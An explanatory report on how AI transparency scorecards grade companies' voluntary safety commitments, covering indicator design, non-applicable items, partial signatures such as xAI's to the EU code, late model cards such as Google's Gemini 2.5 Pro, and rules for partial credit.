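# Grading Partial and Unverified Commitments in AI Transparency Scorecards

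## What AI transparency scorecards grade

An AI transparency scorecard is a published comparison that grades several AI companies on the same list of items. University researchers and nonprofit groups have produced them since 2023, when large developers began making formal promises to governments about the safety and openness of their models. Most of those promises are voluntary commitments, meaning no law required them. A company that signs all or part of a set of commitments is called a signatory.

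Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that voluntary measures carry no penalty for non-compliance and often no monitoring. A company can therefore stay out, claim to take part while changing nothing, do some of what it promised, or do all of it in a way that nobody outside can see. Scorecards are meant to show which of these has happened, but the people who compile them usually work from outside the company and have no power to demand documents.

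Each item on a scorecard is an indicator, with a stated rule for when a company earns credit. Graders work mostly from disclosure, which is information that a company releases about its own practices. Much of it is self-report, meaning the company's own statement, in a published document or a survey reply, that it does something. Graders rarely see implementation, which is what the company actually does, so they infer it from the other material. A single mark can therefore fail to distinguish whether the company promised something, whether it said what it did, whether it did it, and whether an outsider has checked.

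### One promise, four questions

In July 2023, seven companies promised to let outsiders test their models before release. The White House fact sheet, which the policy archive AGORA keeps as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), describes internal and external security testing, done partly by independent experts.

Whether a company promised outside testing for a given model depends on the wording of the commitments as well as the list of signatories. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) applies its model-specific commitments only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, examples of which include GPT-4 and Claude 2. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (September 2023) instead sets the threshold at the signatory's own most advanced model. A company about to release its best model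 yet, but one weaker than GPT-4, would therefore have promised outside testing under the September wording but not under the July wording.

Suppose the promise does apply, and the company releases the model with a model card, a document describing how the model performs and how the company tested it. If one line of the card states that outside experts took part, the company has made a disclosure, though a thin one. A fuller disclosure would name the testers, the version they used, the access they had and what they found. A company can publish a full account of its outside testing without having signed a commitment, and signing one does not guarantee that it will publish anything.

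A developer's practice can differ from both what it promised and what it disclosed. It may have had testers at work for weeks without mentioning it, or it may report testing in its model card after giving testers a few hours with an early version. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, acknowledge that their own ratings have this problem. Because they take company documents at face value, they may underrate a company with strong internal practices and sparse documentation, and overrate one with detailed commitments and poor follow-through. They write that outsiders cannot tell the two apart without independent auditing.

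Independent verification means that someone outside the company has confirmed a claim after seeing evidence the company did not write. In the example, an outside tester examines the model, but that does not verify the separate claim that the company kept its promise about testing. A model card that names the tester is still a self-report. If the tester publishes its own account, with dates and the access it received, then the claim about that one test has independent verification. A broader claim, such as that the company does this before every major release, would still need someone to check the other releases.

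### The commitments that graders use most

Most of the promises at issue come from five sets of commitments. The first three described here call for companies to report publicly. The duty described for the EU code is to report to a regulator, and press accounts of the newest set mention no public report.

The eight White House commitments of 2023 cover internal and external testing, information sharing, security for model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labelling of AI-generated content, public reporting, research on societal risks, and the use of AI on large social problems. According to Wang and colleagues, seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Under the sixth commitment, signatories publish a report for each significant new model within scope, including the safety evaluations they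 ran and the results of adversarial testing. Wang and colleagues treat this as the only one of the eight that promised public information. But under the first commitment in the White House text, companies also agree to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in those reports. (Red-teaming is testing in which people try to make a model misbehave or show dangerous abilities.) A signatory that doesn't disclose how it red-teams a model within scope has therefore not kept its commitment to disclose, even if it did the testing.

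The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, with 16 signatories, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the central commitment was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a company policy that sets out how the company will assess severe risks, at what threshold a risk becomes intolerable, and what the company will do if a model reaches that threshold. Signatories also promised to be publicly transparent about how they do this, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society.

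Signatories to the Seoul text affirm external red-teaming as a current best practice that they will implement. But the paragraph on transparency only commits them to explain "how, if at all," outsiders help assess a model's risks, so a company could satisfy it by saying that none do.

The G7 Hiroshima reporting framework is closer to a questionnaire than to a list of promises. The G7 governments launched the Hiroshima process in 2023, and it produced a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, built a set of questions around those actions. The framework opened in February 2025 and drew 25 reports in its first round, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out the rules. Companies must answer every question, report at least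 once a year, and attest that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD publishes each report in full. Its staff check that the company comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that no question is blank and that the links work, but they "will not assess or verify the substance." The OECD may remove a company from its list if its information proves inaccurate, and it says that listing a company does not certify compliance with the code. A statement about outside testing in one of these reports is therefore still a self-report, even though it is public and the OECD has checked the report for completeness.

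The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary only in that providers can choose whether to sign it. The EU AI Act places legal duties on providers of general-purpose AI systems that pose systemic risks, whether or not they sign, and a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the regulator, the EU AI Office, safety frameworks that meet specified criteria. A grader who works only from public pages may therefore see less of a signatory's reporting than the regulator does.

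President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page text with four layers:

- internal controls on models during training and deployment;
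- an internal team to check that those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The Accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, likewise says the board committee reviews the auditors' reports, and neither journalist mentions publication. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Accord is an imperfect fit for grading outside tests before release, because its outside assessor checks whether a company's controls work, which may or may not involve testing a new model before the public gets it.

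### The main scorecards and their evidence

Four scorecards come up repeatedly in this subject: the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose latest edition is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025); the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026); the White House study by Wang and colleagues; and the ratings by Stelling and colleagues for the organisation SaferAI. The last column of the table shows each one's criteria for outside testing.

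| Scorecard | What it measures | Evidence it admits | What counts on outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure | Reports that companies write for the index; the team's own search where needed | Information on whether outside parties evaluate risks |
| AI Safety Index | Safety practice, as a panel judges it | Public material and a company survey | Signs that outsiders tested models before deployment |
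| Wang and colleagues | Promises kept | Documents that the company itself released | Company documents that show external red-teaming |
| SaferAI ratings | Quality of published safety frameworks | The framework text alone | A written commitment to outside evaluation or audit |

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives companies credit for making information public, whether or not they pledged to. Its indicators cover the data and computing power used to build a model, the model itself, and its use and effects in the world. In 2023 the team compiled what companies had already made public. In 2024 it required companies to submit reports, in which they could release information for the first time. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues asked for reports again and gathered the material themselves for six of the 13 companies, with AI agents helping in the search. The index measures public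 disclosure, so a high score does not mean that the practices disclosed are sound.

To test whether companies kept their promises, Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text. They scored 16 companies on what the companies themselves had released by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly so that each company would control its own score. A company gets the point for external red-teaming, for example, if its own documents are enough to show that it did some. The study is about implementation, but its only evidence is what companies disclose. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may therefore keep a commitment and get no point because it published no evidence.

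SaferAI grades the wording of companies' safety commitments. Stelling and colleagues read the safety frameworks that 12 companies published after the AI Seoul Summit and scored each against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. An earlier SaferAI rating drew on all public documents. The newer one leaves out model cards and research papers because Stelling and colleagues consider a framework a formal commitment to continuing practice, while a model card may record something the company did once. Firm language scores higher than phrases such as "we may consider." The scores measure the quality of the document, so a company can earn credit for committing to a third-party audit and then choose an auditor with too little expertise or independence. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not detect this.

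The AI Safety Index has the widest reach. Its Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies with 37 indicators in six domains, and a panel of seven outside experts reviews the evidence and assigns the grades. The stated focus of the risk assessment domain is "implemented assessments, not stated commitments," and one of its indicators is external safety testing before deployment. The institute also asked companies six questions about this testing in its survey. The information sharing domain has indicators for the Seoul commitments, the EU Code, G7 reporting and engagement with the institute's survey. The overall letter grade therefore combines promises, disclosure and practice, and a reader interested in only one of them has to look at individual domains or indicators.

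Some of the index's evidence does not depend on companies' own claims. The Future of Life Institute includes results from safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), including two from Stanford University. These results are evidence of how a model behaves, but not of whether the company let anyone test it before release.

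## Turning a written commitment into items that can be scored

A voluntary commitment is usually a few sentences of general prose. To score it, a grader has to divide it into indicators and write a rule for each, so that two people reading the same company document would reach the same answer. Wang and colleagues did this for the 2023 White House commitments. They published their rules and a reason for every decision, so readers can check how well the rules worked.

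### From eight commitments to 30 indicators

The White House text mixes specific actions with general reasons for taking them, and it does not specify how much a company must do to fulfil each promise. Wang and colleagues took 30 indicators verbatim from the text, between two and seven from each commitment. Scoring all 16 signatories on them required 480 decisions.

They preferred yes-or-no items because a narrow question leaves scorers less room for personal judgement. They concede that such items lose information, but point out that anyone can combine many small items into a finer scale later. How a grader divides the text also affects how much each promise counts. The commitment on public reporting became seven indicators and makes up 23% of the total mark, while the one on rewards for reporting flaws became two and makes up 7%, although the White House did not rank the commitments that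 way.

To find evidence, the team first collected each company's main documents, such as model cards, technical reports, blog posts and product policies. They then ran a scripted query for each company on each indicator through Perplexity, an AI search service, and reviewed the links it returned. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they graded the company's flagship, meaning its most prominent or most capable model on 31 December 2024.

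Even when a scorecard quotes a commitment verbatim, graders need a rule for what counts as meeting it. On outside testing, for example, companies promised a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" that draws on independent experts. Wang and colleagues interpreted this as requiring a structured exercise devoted to external red-teaming and a description of what the outsiders did. IBM reported that an outside firm had red-teamed its Granite model but got no point because it did not describe how the firm worked. Cohere got the point for taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a 2023 event that several developers joined. A reader could reasonably think IBM's arrangement was closer to the promise, since the firm tested the model being graded.

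The seventh commitment, on research into societal risks, needed more interpretation. In it, companies promise to empower trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research, advance privacy, protect children, and work proactively to manage the risks of AI. Wang and colleagues made an indicator from each of the first four promises but not from the last, which would be hard to score with a yes or no.

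A trust and safety team handles abuse and harm on a company's products. "Empowering" such a team could mean many things, so the scorers used a two-part test. The company must explicitly identify the team, and its documents must indicate that the team has adequate resources "and/or" the authority to address risks. The body of the paper uses "and/or", but the appendix of criteria uses "and", which would require both resources and authority.

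Only Google and Inflection passed. Google's trust and safety team reviews products before launch, and Inflection authorised its safety team to block malicious users. Both are evidence of authority, but the recorded reasons do not mention staff or budget, so the scorers seem to have applied the looser version. Under the stricter version, perhaps no company would have passed.

Because the item requires a company to identify a trust and safety team, a company that gives the same work to a body with another name can also fail. OpenAI had formed a Safety and Security Committee and Cohere had a Responsibility Council, but neither received the point because the scorers found no relevant mention of a trust and safety team.

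The other indicators in this commitment were easier to pass. Apple earned the research point by publishing papers on AI safety, and the privacy point through privacy research and a private system for running AI in the cloud. Inflection belonged to an industry working group on safety but missed the research point because it showed no contribution of its own.

### Results at the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues presented the study at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society in October 2025. The conference paper's results section gives a mean score of 53.3% and a median of 50.0%. Its abstract gives the mean as 54%, and a preprint version gives 52.3%, so anyone who cites the mean should name the version.

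In the conference version, OpenAI scored highest with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple scored lowest with four points (13.3%), but it had signed only about five months before the team stopped collecting evidence, while every other company had signed at least 15 months before. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Across all companies, scores were lowest for securing model weights.

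The top six places went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Some of this gap comes from the choice of items, because forum membership alone earned two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a body that shares information on risks. Those two points can explain at most 6.7 percentage points of the 33.7-point gap.

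These scores describe the end of 2024. The team graded flagship models including OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3, which both companies have since replaced. The results are not evidence of what any signatory does now.

### Vague wording

Wang and colleagues treat the seventh commitment as the clearest case of vagueness. A company might protect children by stopping its models from producing sexual abuse material, or by monitoring how young children use its chatbot. The White House did not specify which it meant, so Wang and colleagues had to supply their own standard. They gave credit for constructive steps that met what they considered a minimum for public accountability, even if the company was also doing something that worked against the goal.

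Meta earned the child-protection point under this standard because it had partnerships with Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, and with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. But encryption also protects privacy, which companies promised to advance in the same sentence of the commitment. A yes-or-no item cannot reflect that conflict, so Meta's point shows only that the partnerships exist.

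The scorers were much stricter about another broad promise, to support initiatives that help citizens understand the "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact" of AI, and no company passed. Microsoft and OpenAI had launched a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI no point for it because the fund's description covered AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations or impact. They gave Microsoft no point for a series on AI's potential with the comedian Trevor Noah because it happened only once, although the indicator does not require an initiative to continue.

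If the scorers had read "protect children" as strictly as they read the item on public understanding, Meta might well have failed it. If they had applied the looser standard to both, Microsoft and OpenAI could have passed the item on public understanding. The results on these two items therefore depend on how strictly the scorers read each one, as well as on what the companies did.

Changing a rule can also change a score when the evidence stays the same. In one version of the score sheet, Wang and colleagues gave Salesforce the point for internal red-teaming because it had reported 19 internal exercises. In another, they withheld the point because they saw no evidence that the exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security, all areas listed in the commitment. The narrower reading is closer to the text. Wang and colleagues explain that they developed their criteria while scoring,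 as disagreements came up. That is a sensible way to find out what a rule needs to specify, but a grader who tightens a rule partway through has to rescore every company under the new rule.

### One consortium and 16 points

As part of the commitment on information sharing, companies promised to establish or join a forum for developing shared standards and best practices in AI safety. All 16 belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology had set up, so all 16 received the point. This is faithful to the text, since joining a forum was enough to meet the commitment. But the point adds 3.3 percentage points to every score, so it doesn't help distinguish between companies, and it accounts for one of Apple's four points.

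An item that every company passes can still be informative. All 16 companies earned both the consortium point and the point for reporting what their models can do, but the reporting point required each company to publish something of its own. The consortium point required only a membership list, which does not show whether a company contributed anything or even attended a meeting. The item on external red-teaming has a similar weakness, since Cohere, Nvidia and Scale AI all passed it by taking part in the same Red Teaming Challenge.

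Wang and colleagues partly made up for this by writing separate items on what companies share. A company got a further point if its forum controlled who could join and handled sensitive information about risks. The scorers did not think the consortium clearly did so, and only seven companies earned the point. For another item, on sharing information with governments, the scorers required non-public information and found no evidence that companies were passing any to the government through the consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, because their agreements gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

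The count falls from 16 companies to seven, then two, as the items move from joining a body to sharing something specific. The item that seven companies passed still relies mostly on membership. In the score sheet, Wang and colleagues justify the point for Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with the same sentence, that the Frontier Model Forum shares information "as desired." To measure conduct, a grader would have to ask for something the individual company did, such as leading a working group or contributing to a published standard.

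### Items that do not apply

Companies averaged 92.2% on watermarking and provenance, the labelling of AI-generated content, which was far higher than on any other commitment, and 14 companies had full marks. But the commitment covers only audio and visual content, and according to the conference version, only eight companies made models that produce either. Wang and colleagues gave the other eight all four points by default. The companies that did make such models averaged 83.9%, still the highest for any commitment. The default points therefore explain only part of the high average, but they affect individual companies' total scores more.

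Awarding points for items that do not apply to a company can be defended logically, because a company that generates no images has not broken a promise to label them. But readers take a point as a sign that the company did something. Scorers can instead mark these items "not applicable" and leave them out of both the points and the total. A company with 11 of 30 points, four of them for items that do not apply, scores 36.7%. Without those four items, it has 7 of 26, or 26.9%.

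Inflection is a real example. Its 11 points in the released score sheet include four that Wang and colleagues gave it because its flagship models did not generate audio or images. Adobe also has 11 points but earned its four for watermarking. The two companies tie at 36.7% in the published ranking, but they are almost ten percentage points apart when those four items are excluded for Inflection. The table gives the same calculation for two more companies.

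| Company | Points in the score sheet | Free points | Score without the free items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | 11 of 30 (36.7%) | 0 | 11 of 30 (36.7%) |
| Inflection | 11 of 30 (36.7%) | 4 | 7 of 26 (26.9%) |
| IBM | 16 of 30 (53.3%) | 4 | 12 of 26 (46.2%) |
| Palantir | 14 of 30 (46.7%) | 7 | 7 of 23 (30.4%) |

Free points help low-scoring companies most. If a company has *s* points out of *n*, and *k* of them are free, removing the free items lowers its score from *s*/*n* to (*s* − *k*)/(*n* − *k*). With four free points out of 30, the drop in percentage points is 100 × (30 − *s*)/195, which is 9.7 for Inflection, 7.2 for IBM, and zero for a company with all 30 points. Free points therefore make the gap between weak and strong companies look smaller than it is on the items that apply to them.

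These points can also reverse a ranking, as they did for Palantir. It received the four watermarking points and three more for securing model weights because, to the scorers' knowledge, it was not a frontier model developer. With those seven points it is ten percentage points ahead of Adobe, and without them it is six behind. The body of the paper gives Palantir only 36.7%, or 11 points, which suggests that figure omits the three points for securing model weights. Anyone reusing the results should recount from the score sheet.

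The exemption is also applied unevenly. Palantir got zero on all three red-teaming items for lack of evidence, although a company that develops no frontier models would have little to red-team under commitments about new models. Inflection received a point for setting up a new bounty programme for people who report flaws, but got zero on whether it had added AI systems to an existing programme, because it had no existing programme. If that item is also left out, Inflection's score is 7 of 25, or 28.0%.

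To avoid these problems, a grader needs a test for whether an item applies, fixed before scoring and the same for every company. The test should depend on something outsiders can observe, such as whether a model produces images, because companies benefit from arguing that awkward items don't apply to them. The result also depends on which models the grader considers. Nvidia got its watermarking points because its flagship models did not generate audio or images, a test that ignores any other models it offers. When items are left out, each remaining item counts for more, and the companies' percentages no longer cover the same questions. Publishing the points and the denominator beside each percentage lets readers see this.

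### Writing commitments that graders can score

Graders can fix some of these problems in their own rules, but others come from the commitments themselves. Wang and colleagues advise governments to state the specific goal of each commitment and what evidence would be enough to show completion. For instance, the White House did not indicate how much red-teaming it wanted. Wang and colleagues suggest putting such details in an appendix so that the main text stays readable for the public.

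They also recommend writing commitments for a particular company or role in the AI supply chain, which runs from model developers to the businesses that build products on their models. The White House asked essentially the same of all 16 signatories, including some that largely do not develop models. Its 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse came closer to this advice. Meta and Microsoft have different obligations under them, reflecting the different platforms where people might share such images. A grader using commitments like these would have fewer items to exempt.

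Finally, Wang and colleagues recommend requiring companies to show publicly what they did. Each signatory could, for example, publish a report six months after signing that lists its actions under every commitment. They particularly want these reports to clarify whether a company changed its behaviour after signing or would have done the same things anyway. Anthropic already keeps a web page that matches its commitments to its actions. Wang and colleagues present it as a model for other companies, but note that it does not establish that Anthropic met their standard or the White House's.

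## Scoring a company that signed or kept only part of a commitment

Even with well-written indicators, some cases are hard to grade because many companies meet only part of a commitment. A company may sign only part of the text, or sign all of it and keep only part. It may also keep a promise late, or follow the wording but miss its purpose. If graders mark all of these cases "partial", readers can't see differences that matter to them.

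### Signing part of the text

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. On 31 July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI said it would sign the safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories and mentions xAI separately underneath. According to the Commission, the transparency and copyright chapters, which xAI did not sign, are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety chapter is relevant only to the few whose models pose systemic risks.

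xAI still has legal duties in the areas covered by the two chapters it did not sign, and the Commission says it must show its compliance there by "alternative adequate means." A grader can therefore record that xAI did not sign those chapters, but cannot infer that it broke the rules they cover.

Counting signed chapters can also mislead. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signing the safety chapter is optional for providers that neither develop models with systemic risk nor intend to. Such a provider could sign only the other two chapters and still have accepted everything that applies to it.

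The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index describes each company's position in words, so readers can see exactly what each one accepted. It lists xAI as "Signed up to the Safety and Security Chapter," Meta as "Declined to sign," and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba as "No public stance." The other companies are listed as "Signed."

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues note that xAI "partially signed on," but they count it among eight signatories when they compare average scores. The signatories average 45.0 out of 100 and the five non-signatories average 33.8, a gap of 11.2 points. Without xAI, which scored 14, the remaining signatories average 49.4 and the gap grows to 15.6. If xAI is counted as a non-signatory, the gap is 18.9, more than two-thirds larger than when it is counted as a signatory.

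Wan and colleagues state that their average includes xAI, so readers can redo the calculation. They also believe that the code, which came out midway through their study, had not affected the transparency they measured. Still, xAI did not sign the transparency chapter, so it is an odd company to count as a signatory in a study of transparency. Since xAI is the only partial signatory, the simplest solution is to leave it out of both groups and report its score separately.

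### Keeping part of a promise

A company can also sign a whole commitment and keep only part of it. Mistral and Z.ai, for example, signed the Seoul commitments but have not published the safety framework at their centre, according to the Future of Life Institute. A company that has published something, but perhaps not enough, is harder to score.

System prompts, the standing instructions that shape how a model responds to its users, are a good example. In February and May 2025, someone made unauthorised changes to the prompts of xAI's chatbot Grok, and after the second change Grok made racially charged statements. xAI responded by publishing the prompts and promising to update them regularly. The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index gives December 2025 as the date of the last update. xAI clearly kept its promise to publish. Whether it kept its promise to update depends on what "regularly"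 means and on whether the prompts changed after December, which readers cannot tell from the published files alone.

Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024, and it committed to logging changes. The published versions leave out the descriptions of the tools the model can use, as the programmer Simon Willison reported in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute found that this was still true in 2026. The updates also don't apply to Anthropic's API, through which other businesses build on the model.

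The two indexes set different requirements for this kind of disclosure. The Future of Life Institute defines full transparency as the exact prompts in use, a history of versions and an explanation of key design decisions, and Anthropic falls short of that. Wan and colleagues ask only whether the company discloses the default prompt for at least one distribution channel, and Anthropic passed. Neither standard is wrong, but only the Future of Life Institute's lets a reader see that Anthropic's disclosure is incomplete.

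### Keeping a promise late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by a campaign group, cites a Google product head as explaining that the company considered the release "experimental." Anyone could already use the model for free. Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release. According to TIME, it added a 17-page document with details of specific evaluations on 28 April. A longer report appeared in late June.

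In August, PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers called Google's delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and criticised the card for lacking substantive detail on outside evaluations (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. In April, it had told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged was "inaccurate," and that a fuller technical report would follow when it made the final version generally available.

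Both sides have a case because the promises set no clear deadline. Google and the other Seoul signatories promised to "publicly report" on their models' capabilities and risks. Fortune (2025) reported that critics said the missing card also broke Google's White House commitment on public reporting. Google eventually published a report, but people need safety information most when they start using a model, and a card that arrives weeks later is too late for the decisions they have already made. The lawmakers' reading is closer to the purpose of the promise, although the wording allows Google's.

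Google's score would have depended on the grading date. A grader with a cutoff of 1 April would have found no report, while one with a cutoff of 31 December would have found a long report and might have given full credit. Giving half credit for lateness would make Google's detailed but late report look the same as a thin one that another company published on time.

A better solution is to use two indicators, one for what the report contains and one for whether it was available at release. The grader should also publish the number of days between the model's release and the report's publication. This requires defining "release" as the day the public can first use the model, whatever the company calls it. The lawmakers asked Google to adopt this definition, commit to a fixed timetable for its reports, and name the outside testers for each release and say when they did their work.

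The same case shows why the parts of a report need separate dates. The April document mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. A spokesperson later gave TIME some of the names, including the UK institute and the evaluation firm Apollo Research. A grader might accept that statement as late disclosure of the testers, but it is still Google's own account.

### Keeping the letter but not the aim

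A company can do exactly what a text requires and still face criticism for defeating its purpose. OpenAI's restructuring is a recent example, although it involves a binding agreement rather than a voluntary commitment. In October 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general that left its original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new for-profit company. A year later, the *OpenAI Report Card*, published by critics of the company, rated OpenAI on nonprofit control as "Met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent."

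The memorandum gave the Foundation a year to add one director who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. That raised the number of such directors from one to two, on a board of 11. The critics argue that the other nine have a conflict between the nonprofit's mission and the interests of the company's investors.

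There is also evidence that the agreement preserved some control. The California Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), said it had secured concessions to ensure that safety would be a priority and that charitable assets would be used for their intended purpose. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, criticizes the arrangement but describes a special class of share that lets the Foundation control the company's board even if it sells its 26% stake. The Foundation therefore has formal power over the company's board, but the critics' strongest point is that the two boards have nearly the same members.

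A grader should give OpenAI full credit for meeting the requirement to add a director. The memorandum required one new director within a year, and the Foundation appointed one in time. If two independent directors out of 11 are too few, much of the fault lies in the agreement. The critics also suggest the appointment was a public relations move, but a grader cannot score a motive from outside.

Graders can still assess whether a company served the aim of a commitment if they use a separate item and quote the text that states the aim. Without that item, a company can avoid a promise by defining a model as outside its scope. Google called its model experimental, and Nolan reports that OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model." A grader who considers only the wording of the commitment may have to accept both explanations, but one who also considers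 the aim can ask whether the public received the information the promise was supposed to provide.

### Rules for partial credit

Suppose a commitment has four equally important parts. Company A signs all four, keeps two, half-keeps another and does nothing about the last. Company B signs one part and keeps it. Both scores depend on the scoring rule, and Company B's also depends on whether the grader counts the three parts it never signed.

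| Rule | Company A | Company B, against its own promise | Company B, against all four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no for each part | 50% | 100% | 25% |
| Full, half or no credit | 62.5% | 100% | 25% |
| Scale with quarter steps | 56.25% to 68.75% | 100% | 25% |
| All-or-nothing | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Written status | Signed four; kept two, half-kept one, did not keep one | Signed one; kept it | Signed one and kept it; did not sign three |

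Yes-or-no scoring gives Company A nothing for the half-kept part. Its main advantage is that graders tend to agree. For the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, two team members independently made each of 1,300 yes-or-no decisions and agreed on 89.4% of them, up from about 85% in the previous two editions. But whoever writes a yes-or-no item still has to decide how much partial fulfilment is enough for a yes.

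Wan and colleagues both raised and lowered that threshold in 2025. Earlier editions gave a point for a clear description of several of a model's capabilities, even if it was incomplete. The new item requires a list of the capabilities that the company specifically optimised for in the later stages of training, so some answers that used to pass now fail. But for training data, companies now need to list only the five largest sources of each type instead of every source.

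Ranking Digital Rights, a research initiative that grades technology and telecommunications companies on human rights, gives half credit for partial disclosure. Under its *Methods & Standards*, each of 58 indicators consists of elements that earn 100 points for full disclosure, 50 for partial disclosure and 0 for none. The average excludes elements that do not apply. Disclosure is partial if it meets "some but not all aspects of the element" or is not comprehensive enough. The rule is simple enough for a large index, and the 2025 edition covers 14 digital platforms and 43 of their services.

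Half credit gives Company A 62.5%, which is a more accurate score than 50%. But the middle category is wide, so a company that meets one of five aspects gets the same 50 points as one that meets four. A company that half-keeps all four parts of a commitment also gets the same 50% as one that fully keeps two and ignores the rest. Graders can often avoid half marks by splitting an item. If the half-kept part consists of a report and a list of outside testers, each can be a yes-or-no item worth half as much, and readers can see which is missing.

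Finer scales help when quality varies by degree and the item does not divide neatly. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes six grades, from A to F, for each of seven criteria, such as credibility and openness to outside scrutiny, and gives 21 indicators to help graders interpret the criteria. An A means the framework fully satisfies the criterion and could improve only marginally. A C means it satisfies the core aspects but has "notable" areas for improvement, and a D means it partially satisfies the criterion and has "major" areas for improvement.

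Company A could reasonably get either a C or a D on this scale, depending on whether the two parts it kept were the core of the commitment and whether the grader thought the gaps notable or major. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that the middle grades are hard to tell apart, that many of the criteria rely on subjective judgement, and that few people have the expertise to apply some of them. Each grade combines three tests: how far the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room it has to improve, and whether the effort matches the stakes. In the grade descriptions, these rise and fall together, so a company that met most of a criterion with little effort would not fit any grade well.

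SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks also grade by degree, but on many narrow criteria. For each of their 780 scores, Stelling and colleagues published quotations from the framework, their reasoning and suggested improvements. This lets a company or another researcher challenge a particular score, though it doesn't make the judgements objective. Published reasoning matters more on a fine scale than on a yes-or-no one. In the worked example, moving the half-kept part by one quarter step changes Company A's total by 6.25 percentage points, and readers need to know why the grader chose that step.

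All-or-nothing scoring gives Company A zero, the same as a company that did nothing. Scorecard designers can adopt this rule without naming it. One item in the Foundation Model Transparency Index gives credit only if a company discloses *all* basic properties of its model, including its input and output types, size, components and architecture. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points in the group of indicators that contains this item. Wan and colleagues note that developers' documentation may include the input and output types but omit the rest. A company that discloses only those two properties scores zero on the item, the same as one that discloses none.

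All-or-nothing scoring does make sense when the parts are useless separately. Under the same index, a company gets credit for a reproducible evaluation only if it releases both code and prompts. An outsider with only one of them cannot repeat the test as the company ran it, so half credit would overstate how reproducible the evaluation is.

A written status with no number is the most informative row in the table, and it avoids having to decide what a half-kept promise is worth. The AI Safety Index uses this approach for signatures. For example, it marks the Chinese companies' G7 submissions as missing and notes that the companies are not based in a G7 country. Somebody still has to weigh these statuses eventually. The index's expert panel turns them and other evidence into grades, and the entry for xAI does not show how much its partial signature affected its grade.

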